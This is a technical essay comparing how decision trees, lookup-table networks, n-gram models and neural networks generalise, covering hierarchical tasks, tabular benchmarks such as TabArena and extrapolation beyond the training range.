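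Deep networks needed about n_c × m^L examples to get the error below a tenth of the error rate from guessing, where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. With eight classes, eight synonyms, three levels and groups of two, that is 4,096 examples out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. In tests with inputs of four features, two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs just to get the error down to 70 per cent of the rate from guessing. Depth alone wasn't enough, since deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the levels of the task.

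The successful networks had learned the synonyms. When Cagnetta and colleagues replaced a group of features with one of its synonyms, the trained network's internal state hardly changed from the second layer on. The networks became insensitive to these swaps at the same number of examples at which their error dropped. This result rules out a plain lookup table, and the lazy networks' failure shows that a similarity measure fixed in advance was not enough. The result doesn't rule out coverage as *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* defines it, because exchanging synonyms is a fragment swap that the definition allows.

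The original evidence was mostly experimental. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the task with close to m^L examples. Their proof assumes that the network is trained one layer at a time and that its layout already matches the grouping of the features. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture.

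Ren, Dandi and colleagues also give three conditions that are enough for this kind of learning in stages:

- The label correlates with the lower-level parts, so the first layers can learn something before the later ones have learned anything.
- Those layers can fit this signal without also fitting parts of the target that belong to later layers.
- Fitting the signal gives the early layers features that later layers can reuse.

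Parity fails the first condition because, with uniform inputs, no group of bits smaller than the whole string gives any information about the label. It does have the right hierarchical structure, since you can combine the bits in pairs and then combine the results. In Cagnetta's task, the random rules usually create correlations between low-level features and the label by chance, because some of these features appear more often than others in a given class.

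Parity becomes learnable if the target also includes simpler terms that supply the missing signal. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) write each bit as +1 or −1, so the parity of a group is the product of its bits. For 16 bits, their target is a weighted sum of eight products of two bits, four products of four, two products of eight, and the product of all 16, which is full parity and accounts for a quarter of the target's variance. A network can learn the pairs first, multiply them to get the groups of four, and so on up to the full product. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

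This target is a counterexample to the idea that every method needs an example for each piece. Changing any one of the 16 bits always changes the target's value, so an exact tree needs all 65,536 leaves. However, the network's training procedure is a non-standard one that adds one layer at a time and keeps only the products that help to predict the target. Ren, Wang and Lee also prove that, as the number of bits grows, networks of constant depth can't approximate such targets if their units are smooth and their weights stay small. A shallow ReLU network with larger weights could represent the same sum exactly by computing each product with the construction for parity.

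The advantage also appears for targets that aren't made of bits. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a target that computes several quadratic features of d numbers and then applies another quadratic function to those features. A fixed kernel treats the result as a general fourth-degree polynomial and needs about d⁴ examples. A method that recovers the intermediate features first should need about d^(2+ε), where d^ε is the number of those features. With 100 inputs and ten intermediate features, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million examples for the kernel and 100,000 for the other method.

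In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell at about the predicted number of examples. But the lower figure depends on an unproven step in the analysis, and Tabanelli and colleagues used a method based on eigenvectors instead of gradient descent. So the result shows how much working in stages could reduce the number of examples a learner needs, but it does not prove that an ordinary network would achieve that reduction.

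The gap can be exponential even if the number of inputs stays the same. For example, ten small layers can fold a line segment in half ten times, producing a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) shows that for targets that have short layered descriptions and oscillate very rapidly, the neural tangent kernel can need exponentially more examples than the best possible method. According to the paper, this is not a general comparison between kernels and networks.

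### What the data must be like

Some common kinds of structure give deep networks no special advantage. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that a fixed kernel can also benefit when the target changes smoothly or the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface. If the label depends on only a few directions in the input space, a network that learns those directions can do much better than a fixed kernel, but one hidden layer is often enough. A tree may also do well if each direction is a single feature and individual splits carry some signal. It does worse when a direction mixes many features, because it must approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps.

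Deep networks have an advantage in these results when the target has many distinct cases built from a few reused parts, and when each part's effect on the labels can be detected before the network has learned the other parts. The layers also have to adapt to the data, since the lazy networks in Cagnetta's experiments didn't benefit from the hierarchy. How far real data have these properties is an empirical question.

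Adding two numbers meets both conditions fairly well. The same digit sums and carrying rule apply in every column, and each part of the problem gives some information about the answer. For example, if the last digit of one number is 9, there is a 90 per cent chance of a carry, and if it is 0 there is none. Adding 20 random digits and reporting only the last digit of the total takes an equally short procedure, but knowing 19 of the digits gives no information about the answer, so this task has the same difficulty as parity.

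Showing the running total after each digit would remove the difficulty, because each step would depend on only two digits. Ren, Dandi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Daniely that deep networks can learn hierarchical targets when they are given the correct intermediate results during training. So the number of examples a network needs can depend both on how compact the rule is and on whether the training data include the intermediate steps.

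## Trees, lookup tables and networks trained on the same data

Researchers can only find out by experiment whether real data have the structure that favours networks. They train forests, lookup tables and networks on the same examples and compare their accuracy on held-out examples from the same source. On images and text, networks are more accurate than trees and lookup tables once they have enough examples. On tabular data, trees were still more accurate in 2022. Networks have since overtaken them, but the best of these networks are trained on artificial datasets before they are given the real one.

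### Forests and networks on images and sound

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 is a harder collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, turned each collection into a two-way task: telling the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and telling the first five classes of photograph from the last five. He reduced every pixel to one bit (one bit per colour for the photographs) and ran several standard methods without tuning them specially. They had the following accuracy on the test images:

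| Method | Digits | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | 98% | 71% |
| Label of the nearest training image | 97% | 63% |
| Random forest | 96% | 66% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of pixels) | 87% | 56% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image. On the MNIST digits, it made about half as many errors as the forest. But copying the label of the most similar training image also beat the forest, so most test digits must closely match a training image. High accuracy on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything more general than a good set of stored examples.

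Matching pixels is a much poorer guide to what a photograph shows, and the nearest-image method did worse on photographs than both the forest and the network. The network beat the forest by five points. The forest had only ten trees for the digits and 300 for the photographs, so a better-tuned forest might have narrowed the gap. Chatterjee thought a more modern network might also have done better.

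Whether a network or a decision forest is more accurate depends on the number of training examples. Xu, Kinfu and colleagues (2021), in *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests*, trained both on sets of up to 10,000 photographs. The models had to distinguish three or eight classes, or 90 classes from a similar collection called CIFAR-100. With very few photographs, the forest was more accurate. The networks overtook it at roughly 100 photographs when they could train for as long as they needed, and at roughly 1,000 when they were limited to the forest's training time.

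With 10,000 photographs, the best model was always ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. The comparison isn't fair, because ResNet-18 had already been trained on other images and only its last layer needed retraining. However, a much simpler five-layer network performed almost as well.

Xu and colleagues found no such lead on audio data. They used recordings of six people saying the ten digits, with at most 480 for training. The forest was the most accurate model at nearly every sample size, and the pre-trained ResNet was the worst, presumably because it had too few examples.

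A convolutional network also starts with information that a forest lacks. The forest receives a CIFAR photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers that doesn't show which pixels are neighbours. If you shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the forest would do just as well, but the convolutional network would lose most of the benefit of its filters. So part of the network's lead on images probably comes from an assumption its designers built in. Neither Chatterjee nor Xu and colleagues tested a network without this assumption on the same images, so we can't tell from their results how large that part is.

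Xu and colleagues also argue that forests and networks have the same basic form, which they call "partition and vote". An input to a forest lands in one leaf of each tree, which votes according to the labels of the training cases in it. An input to a ReLU network switches on some of the units in the last hidden layer, and these vote with different strengths. Xu and colleagues trained both models on four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, and found that both divided the plane into convex regions.

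This description is accurate, but it leaves out that a network's regions share weights, so examples in one region can affect the votes in others.

### Training a tree on a network's answers

A tree may do worse than a network because no tree of that size can represent a good enough function, or because the tree learner failed to find a tree that does. An experiment in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) helps to separate these explanations. Frosst and Hinton trained the same kind of tree twice, once on the correct labels and once on a mixture of the labels and a trained network's outputs.

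Their trees are "soft" because each test gives a probability of going right instead of a definite answer. The test computes this probability from a weighted sum of all the pixels. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for each class, and the tree's answer comes from the leaf the input is most likely to reach. Gradient descent adjusts all the tests and leaves together, instead of choosing one test at a time.

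The trees had eight levels of tests for MNIST and for Connect4, a collection of board positions in which the task is to predict who wins the game. They had nine levels for Letter, a collection of numerical measurements of printed capitals. The test accuracies were:

| Data | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with network outputs | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
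| Connect4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the tree's errors fell from 555 to 324, while the network made 79. The training images and the type of tree were the same both times, so at least part of the first tree's shortfall came from training on the labels, not from a limit on what trees of this type can represent.

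Frosst and Hinton attribute the shortfall to the lower part of the tree, where each test is trained on only a small fraction of the data. An eight-level tree has 128 tests in its bottom row. If the 60,000 training images spread evenly, each of these tests has about 470 images from which to set 784 pixel weights, so it can easily fit accidental features of those images. The network's outputs help because they carry more information than a label. For a badly written 3, the label is "3", but the network might give a 10 per cent chance that it is an 8, and the tree can learn from that resemblance.

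Training on the network's outputs closed about half of the gap on MNIST but only about a sixth of it on Letter. The rest could be due to the tree's limited size or to further failures of training, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Frosst and Hinton suggest that with plenty of unlabelled images, the network could label a much larger training set for the tree. A large enough tree could then copy the network very closely, but it would be copying the network's generalisation.

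*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network in polynomial time, faster than the best current algorithms for learning a tree from examples or queries. The algorithm uses the network's internal states as well as its outputs. It finds the tree's paths from those internal states, so it applies only to networks that have in effect already learned a tree.

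### A network made of lookup tables

A lookup table with a row for every possible black-and-white 28 × 28-pixel image would need 2^784 rows, or about 10^236, and the MNIST training images would fill almost none of them. Chatterjee instead used thousands of small tables to test how well a model could generalise if it could only memorise.

Each small table reads a few bits and has one row for each possible pattern, so a table that reads eight bits has 256 rows. Training counts how often the correct answer was 0 and how often it was 1 for each pattern, and stores the more common answer. In one of Chatterjee's toy examples, the pattern 00 occurs four times, once with the answer 0 and three times with the answer 1, so the table stores 1. The pattern 01 never occurs, so the table stores a random answer for it.

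The tables form layers, much like the units of a deep network. The main MNIST experiment used five layers of 1,024 tables, followed by a single table that gave the final answer. Each table in the first layer read eight pixels picked at random, and each later table read the outputs of eight random tables in the layer before. Every table was trained to predict the final answer, which was whether the digit was 5 or more. Training needed no gradient descent or search, and an experiment usually took less than 30 seconds.

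This network was correct on 89 per cent of the training images and 87 per cent of the test images. On the training images, the average accuracy of a single table rose with depth, from 61 per cent in the first layer to 74, 83, 87 and 88 per cent in the next four.

Chatterjee then varied the number of bits each lookup table reads. The table below adds the average number of training images per lookup-table row, which is 60,000 divided by the number of rows. The images are spread across the rows much less evenly than this average suggests.

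| Bits per table | Rows | Images per row | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy with shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 15,000 | 66% | 66% | 51% |
| 8 | 256 | 234 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 15 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 4 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

Larger tables fit the training data better, but test accuracy fell steeply beyond 12 bits. Many rows then had few or no training examples, so lookups for a new image often returned random entries or entries based on a single example. With small tables, even a new image usually leads to rows that many training images have filled.

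Small tables can do well if there are enough layers. On the easier task of telling one digit from another, networks of two-bit tables, which store only four answers each, kept improving as layers were added, up to 32. With the best table size for each pair, accuracy was above 98 per cent for 31 of the 45 pairs of digits, and 95 per cent for the hardest pair, 4 and 9.

In another experiment, Chatterjee trained the network to classify points as inside or outside a circle, with each coordinate written as ten bits. Half of the points in a 100 × 100 grid were used for training and the other half for testing. Tables with ten-bit inputs memorised the training points perfectly but didn't learn the circle. Tables with two-bit inputs learned a slightly wrong shape, but still classified almost all of the test points correctly.

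On CIFAR-10, the lookup network correctly classified 79 per cent of the training photographs and 63 per cent of the test photographs. Its test accuracy equalled that of the nearest-image method but was below the forest's 66 per cent and the convolutional network's 71 per cent. When the task was to tell two classes apart, accuracy ranged from 61 per cent for cats and dogs to 85 per cent for frogs and ships.

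### Whether the lookup network memorises

Chatterjee calls his method pure memorisation because each table just records which answer went with which pattern. The term describes the training procedure better than it describes the trained network. If a row's answer is the majority among 200 images, deleting one image will rarely change it, so the row is closer to a summary than to a stored case. The term fits much better when each row has only a few examples, and networks with such rows generalise poorly.

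The network with eight-bit tables has about 1.3 million rows in all, compared with 10^236 in the full table. It needs so few because it breaks an image into fragments, and the training data cover almost all of the common fragments. This is still case coverage, but of parts of inputs instead of whole ones. So good generalisation to new images rules out only one kind of lookup, a store of whole images with no way to combine them.

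In the experiment with shuffled labels, Chatterjee's lookup tables fitted real labels more easily than random ones. With 12 bits per table, the same network of tables could fit 82 per cent of random labels and, when trained on real labels, classify 90 per cent of test images correctly. Deep networks similarly take longer to fit random labels than real ones, and some researchers have read this as a sign that they do something other than memorise when the data are real. Since Chatterjee's method only counts, a difference of this kind can't show that a deep network has found rules.

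The convolutional network was still eight points more accurate than the best lookup network on both tasks. Part of that lead may come from its built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Chatterjee also points out that gradient descent can learn useful intermediate features, while all of his tables are trained to predict the final answer directly. His method would fail on parity, for example, because tables that read only some of the bits would pass no useful information to the next layer.

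Some networks also use lookup tables to store the results of arithmetic instead of training examples. *Deep Lookup Network* (2025) replaces multiplying inputs by weights with looking up values in small tables, which are adjusted during training. With 33 steps per input and per weight, this network reached 92.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 69.0 per cent on CIFAR-100. Making the tables four times as large hardly changed the accuracy. A model made entirely of lookup tables can therefore do the same job as an ordinary deep network, and its use of tables doesn't show whether it stores its training examples.

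### Counting word sequences

For text, the natural lookup table is an n-gram model, which records how often each word followed each short sequence of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible sequences of five words, so even an enormous collection of text contains very few of them. When a sequence is missing from the table, the model usually drops the earliest word and tries again until it finds a match.

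An n-gram model with this remedy is also a decision tree. It tests the last word first, then the word before it, and so on, and predicts from the deepest node it reaches that has any data.

Infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues described in 2024, applies this idea to about five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It finds the longest match for the preceding text anywhere in that data, with no limit on length, and predicts the token that came next. It was right about 47 per cent of the time on ordinary text, which is high for a method that uses only counts. Adding its predictions to those of neural language models improved on the neural models alone, so the counts contained information that those models had missed.

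A table of counts matches words exactly, so if its text contains "the nurse poured the tea" but not "the doctor poured the coffee", it can relate the two only through the words they share. A neural model represents each word by a list of learned numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so what it learns about nurses can carry over to doctors. When Bengio and colleagues trained a small neural model and several n-gram models on the same text in 2003, the neural model predicted held-out words better. A better measure of similarity between words would be enough to explain this result, without assuming grammar rules.

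### Why trees used to win on tabular data

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, with columns for different kinds of information, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree ensembles with four types of network on 45 tabular datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main test. The researchers tried about 400 settings per model on each dataset, and the tree ensembles performed better however many settings they tried. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on 72 tabular datasets. Forests tended to be more accurate at the larger sample sizes, although the networks' confidence scores matched their accuracy better.

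Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the data to find out why, and identified three reasons:

- **Irregular targets.** They smoothed the training labels by averaging over similar rows. This clearly reduced the accuracy of the trees but had little effect on the networks. The original labels must contain sharp changes that the trees had learned and the networks had missed.
- **Useless columns.** Removing the less informative half of the columns hardly affected the boosted trees. It helped ordinary networks to catch up, and adding columns of random numbers made them fall further behind.
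- **The meaning of each column.** The researchers replaced the columns with random mixtures of them, which is equivalent to rotating the data. An ordinary network learns equally well from the rotated data, but a tree that tests one column at a time does not. After the rotation, the networks were more accurate than the trees.

The last two reasons are connected. Nothing in an ordinary network's design favours the directions in the data that correspond to columns, so it has to learn those directions before it can ignore a useless column. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a proof by Ng that, for any method without such a built-in preference, the number of examples needed can grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

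The rotation experiment is the tabular counterpart of shuffling the pixels in an image. Trees do well on tables partly because they are designed for data in which each column means something by itself, just as convolutional networks do well on images partly because they are designed for data in which neighbouring pixels are related. In both cases, this match can give a model a large advantage even if it hasn't found a more compact rule.

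### Tabular data since 2022

The best neural networks no longer do worse than trees on tabular data, as they did in *When Trees Outdo Neural Networks*. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated comparison that uses 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. Its initial comparison of 16 models tried 200 random settings for most of them and also tested combinations of several versions of the same model. With this tuning and combining, the best networks equalled or beat boosted trees. On small datasets, the best results came from foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance for use on many datasets.

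TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91 per cent of comparisons. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developer of the TabPFN foundation models, gives these ratings for September 2026:

| Model | Type | Default settings | Tuned and combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
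| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,866 | – |
| RealMLP | Network trained from scratch | 1,217 | 1,474 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,178 | 1,404 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,355 | 1,394 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,203 | 1,352 |

Given the gap between them after tuning, RealMLP should beat LightGBM in about 60 per cent of comparisons. With default settings, CatBoost should beat RealMLP about 69 per cent of the time. On the 15 datasets with more than 10,000 training rows, tuned RealMLP and tuned CatBoost are almost level, at 1,608 and 1,600. So a network that learns only from the table has a small lead at best, and it needs a great deal of tuning to gain that lead.

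TabPFN-3.5 should beat tuned LightGBM about 93 per cent of the time, but Elo counts wins, and a model can win often by small margins. Prior Labs is also reporting on its own product, and five of TabArena's seven creators contributed to its report.

Other comparisons also favour foundation models, though less uniformly. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the previous version, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender loses. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared models on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models were among the top five on 88 of them, but trees and simpler methods often were too. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews results on 142 datasets and concludes that foundation models are strongest on small and medium-sized tables whose new rows resemble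 the training rows. Trees and other networks can equal or beat them elsewhere, including on data from later dates and unfamiliar groups in the *Beyond IID* (2026) benchmark.

### What a tabular foundation model gains from other tables

TabPFN takes in all the training rows together with the row to be predicted, and outputs a prediction without changing its weights. Those weights come from earlier training on artificial tables, where it learned how columns and answers tend to be related. LightGBM is trained from scratch on each dataset, so the 93 per cent figure compares two methods that have not learned from the same data.

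TabPFN also combines stored cases with a general procedure, two things that people try to separate in the lookup-table debate. It needs the training rows, or an encoded copy of them, whenever it makes a prediction, so it resembles a method that compares new inputs with stored cases. But its 220 million weights hold a procedure for using such rows that works on tables it has never seen. The procedure might find similar rows and average their answers, or it might work out a formula that fits all of them, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

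Tabular benchmarks are poor tests of whether models learn exact rules. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed datasets in which the columns fully determine the answer, such as those based on poker and chess, and TabArena excludes data generated by a deterministic function. These choices make sense for people who want to predict loan defaults, but they leave out tasks like addition, where finding the rule should help most.

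### How far networks are ahead of trees

The claim that networks generalise far better than trees is strongest for text and for images with at least several hundred examples. Even there, much of the advantage can come from the network's design, such as filters that exploit the layout of an image. With very few examples, a forest is often the better choice, as it was for the recordings of spoken digits.

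The claim is false for tabular data if both models learn only from the table. Foundation models have a large lead over trees on many tables, but at least some of that lead comes from pretraining.

The convolutional network is clearly more accurate than the nearest-image method on photographs, so pixel-by-pixel matching can't explain its accuracy. But the network could still be matching photographs to training images, using features it has learned to measure their similarity.

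## How trees and networks fail outside their training data

Suppose a decision tree and a small network both learn y = x² from examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5, and someone then asks for the value at x = 5. The correct answer is 25. The tree returns at most 6.25, the largest output in its training data. The network that Aytekin rewrote as a tree continues its last straight piece, 3.47x − 2.83, and returns about 14.5. The errors grow further out:

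| x | Correct value | Tree (at most) | Aytekin's network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | about 4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 6.25 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.25 | 31.9 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 6.25 | 170.7 |

This network fails beyond 2.5 because it extends its last straight piece, which is the wrong continuation. Some people infer from failures like these that a network is really a lookup table or a tree, but this one, as described earlier, hasn't stored its training points.

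### Why a tree stops at the edge

A leaf returns the average of its training outputs, so a tree can't predict a value above the largest training output. A tree learner also places its thresholds between training values, so every threshold in this example is below 2.5. Any larger x therefore gets the same result on every test as x = 2.5 and ends up in the same leaf.

The same argument works for trees with several inputs. If you move each out-of-range value back to the nearest end of its training range, the tree's answer doesn't change. A tree trained on sums of numbers up to 99 must therefore give the same answer for 150 + 20 as for 99 + 20.

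A random forest averages its trees, so it has the same ceiling. Boosted trees add up a series of corrections, and the total can go slightly above 6.25. But every tree is constant beyond 2.5, so their sum is also constant there.

A decision tree's prediction stays constant beyond the range of its training data, and sometimes that is correct. For example, if the task is to say whether x is above 1, a tree with a threshold at 1 is right however far x is from the training data.

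### Straight lines beyond the data

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so its output must become a straight line if you move far enough in one direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained networks on several curved functions, and a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions along each direction outside the data. They also proved that the slope approaches a constant at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, but the experiments showed the same pattern for networks of various depths and widths.

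These networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. They did well on linear targets only if the training data surrounded the origin. When one input was constant in the training data, or some inputs were always negative, the errors outside the data were much larger. The sums of numbers from 0 to 99 contain no negative numbers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a ReLU network trained on them will get 150 + 20 right, even though addition is linear.

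Networks with other kinds of unit fail in other ways. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks of 64 units on x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in a straight line. The sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because each sigmoid unit has a maximum output. The third network used GELU, a smooth unit common in transformers. Its output grew roughly linearly on both sides. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but some of the network's units rose to the left and others to the right. At x = 200 the GELU network returned about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

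More data from the same range wouldn't fix this. In another test, Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with small ReLU networks of fixed width and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell by a factor of about eight, mainly because the bends were better placed, but the outermost piece was still a straight line.

According to Rocha and colleagues, for a network to extrapolate exactly, it must be able to represent the target function, and the training data must rule out every other function it can represent. The function |x| consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero can continue it with almost no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but training data that show only three of them don't determine where the other 47 are.

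Trees extrapolate exactly under the same two conditions, except that their pieces are constant instead of straight. A failure to extrapolate exactly therefore shows that the model's form doesn't match the target or that the data didn't determine the target, but not whether the model stored its training cases.

### Building the right operation into a network

A network whose units compute squares can extrapolate x² correctly. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated quadratic targets well. Four-layer networks didn't, because stacking quadratic layers produces higher powers.

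A more useful example is finding the shortest route between two points on a road map. The standard method, called the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates the best known distance to each place:

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

Graph neural networks have a similar structure. They update each place on the map by applying a small network to each of its neighbours and combining the results. If the combining step is a minimum, the small network only has to learn to add two numbers, which is a linear task. If the combining step is a sum, as is more common, the small network has to imitate the minimum, which is not linear.

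Xu and colleagues tested both designs on maps with sizes, layouts and road lengths that were absent from training. The networks with the built-in minimum extrapolated well, but those with sums did not. The gap was much smaller on maps like the training maps, so a test on those alone would have missed most of the difference between a network that follows the right procedure and one that approximates it well only near its training data.

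The inputs can also supply the missing operation. Networks trained to predict how bodies move under gravity did poorly on new masses and distances until Xu and colleagues added the gravitational term for each pair of bodies to the inputs. The term added no information, since it could be calculated from the masses and positions already given, but it left the networks only a nearly linear step to learn.

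A tree doesn't benefit in the same way from having x² as an extra input, because its leaves still limit its output to at most 6.25.

In these experiments, people supplied the non-linear step and the network learned the rest. The results show that a network can carry out a procedure far outside its training data, but not that it would have learned the whole procedure through ordinary training.

### Drifting towards an average answer

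As inputs become less like the training data, the predictions of networks that classify images or text often approach a constant answer rather than continuing a line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, where they trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches.

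This constant is usually close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a 10 per cent chance for each class. For x² on the range from −2.5 to 2.5, with squared error, it would be the average output, about 2.1. A tree also gives a constant answer far from the data, but its answer is the value at the edge of the range, 6.25.

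Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. An unfamiliar image produced weaker signals there because its internal features lined up less well with the weights. The output then depended mostly on the biases, the fixed numbers each unit adds whatever the input. The biases alone gave an output close to the best constant.

They also used the drift to make networks decline to answer when images were unfamiliar. They trained the networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction gives declining the highest reward. The networks declined more often as the images became less familiar, even though their training included no unfamiliar images.

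The pattern has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues don't claim to know exactly when it holds. Rocha and colleagues reconcile it with straight-line extrapolation by pointing to differences between the networks. Many classifiers rescale their internal values and turn their outputs into probabilities, and both steps limit how extreme their outputs can be. A network that predicts an unrestricted number from a few inputs lacks these limits.

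### High confidence far from the data

A classifier can also become more certain as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU classifiers almost always do this far enough away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) relies on the same mechanism, which is that an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays within one linear region.

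Inside that region, the gap between two classes' scores normally grows in proportion to the distance. Suppose the gap is half the distance. At distance 2 the gap is 1, and the usual conversion to probabilities gives the leading class a probability of 73 per cent. The probability rises to 99.3 per cent at distance 10 and 99.995 per cent at distance 20, without any new evidence.

This result is compatible with the drift that Kang and colleagues found, because a rotated or noisy photograph can differ from the training data without having unusually large pixel values. Pixels also have a maximum brightness, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a limited input range prevents the confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

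A tree can be just as overconfident as a network. If 98 of the 100 training cases in a leaf are cats, the tree assigns a 98 per cent chance of "cat" to any input that reaches that leaf, however strange. As inputs get further from the training data, the tree's confidence stays the same while the network's can rise, so a plot of confidence against distance would distinguish the two even where both are wrong.

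### How each method weights its training examples

Domingos's formula, described earlier, expresses a trained network as a weighted sum over its training examples. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) uses a step-by-step version of this idea to compare networks with boosted trees. It estimates how much each training step changes the prediction for a given input, then adds up the changes. The kernel again sets the weight of each training example. In a test on handwritten digits, the estimate stayed very close to the real network's predictions when the training steps were small.

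Boosted trees fit the same formula, with each new tree as one step. If an input x lands in a leaf with 20 training cases, the tree gives each of those cases a weight of 1/20 and all the others a weight of zero. These weights always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, even for an input unlike anything in the training data, but the weights a network gives to training cases are not limited in this way.

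For a single unit that computes wx + b, the kernel between x and a training example at 2 is 2x + 1, which is 6 at x = 2.5, 11 at x = 5 and 101 at x = 50. The kernel measures the example's influence on the prediction, so that influence grows as x moves away from the example, whereas a method that looks up similar cases would give it less weight. This growth produces the right answer at x = 50 if the true relationship is a straight line, but makes the error worse if it isn't.

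Jeffares and colleagues suspected that these unlimited weights explain part of the trees' advantage on irregular tabular data. In four tabular datasets of more than 20,000 rows each, they ranked the rows by distance from the middle of the data along the direction of greatest variation. They removed the most irregular tenth, trained boosted trees and a three-layer network on some of the remaining rows, and gradually increased the number of irregular rows in the test set.

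The trees were more accurate even when the test set contained no irregular rows, and their lead grew as irregular rows were added. The network's most extreme weights also grew larger. On one dataset, of Californian house prices, these weights still rose but stayed well below the largest ones seen in training.

The result supports the explanation without proving it. The weights and the errors rose together, but Jeffares and colleagues didn't test whether limiting the network's weights would remove the extra error. The shared formula is also poor evidence that networks and trees generalise in the same way, because their kernels differ and almost everything that matters about generalisation depends on the kernel.

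### Real changes in the data

In practice, new data usually differs from the training data because it comes from a different hospital, region or year, rather than because a number is twice as large. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares how 19 methods handle such changes on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The methods include three kinds of boosted trees, an ordinary neural network, several networks designed for tables, and methods meant to cope with these changes.

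For the best tuned boosted trees, the fall in accuracy varied a great deal between tasks:

| Prediction | What changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a pupil answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Repayment of a home loan | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients to hospital | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
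| Income above a threshold | Region | −1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks on which tuned baseline models lost accuracy, so their benchmark can't show how often trees fail. Networks did not reliably avoid these losses. Across tasks and methods, accuracy on the new data rose roughly in line with accuracy on the old data, with a correlation of 0.81, and no method consistently beat the baselines.

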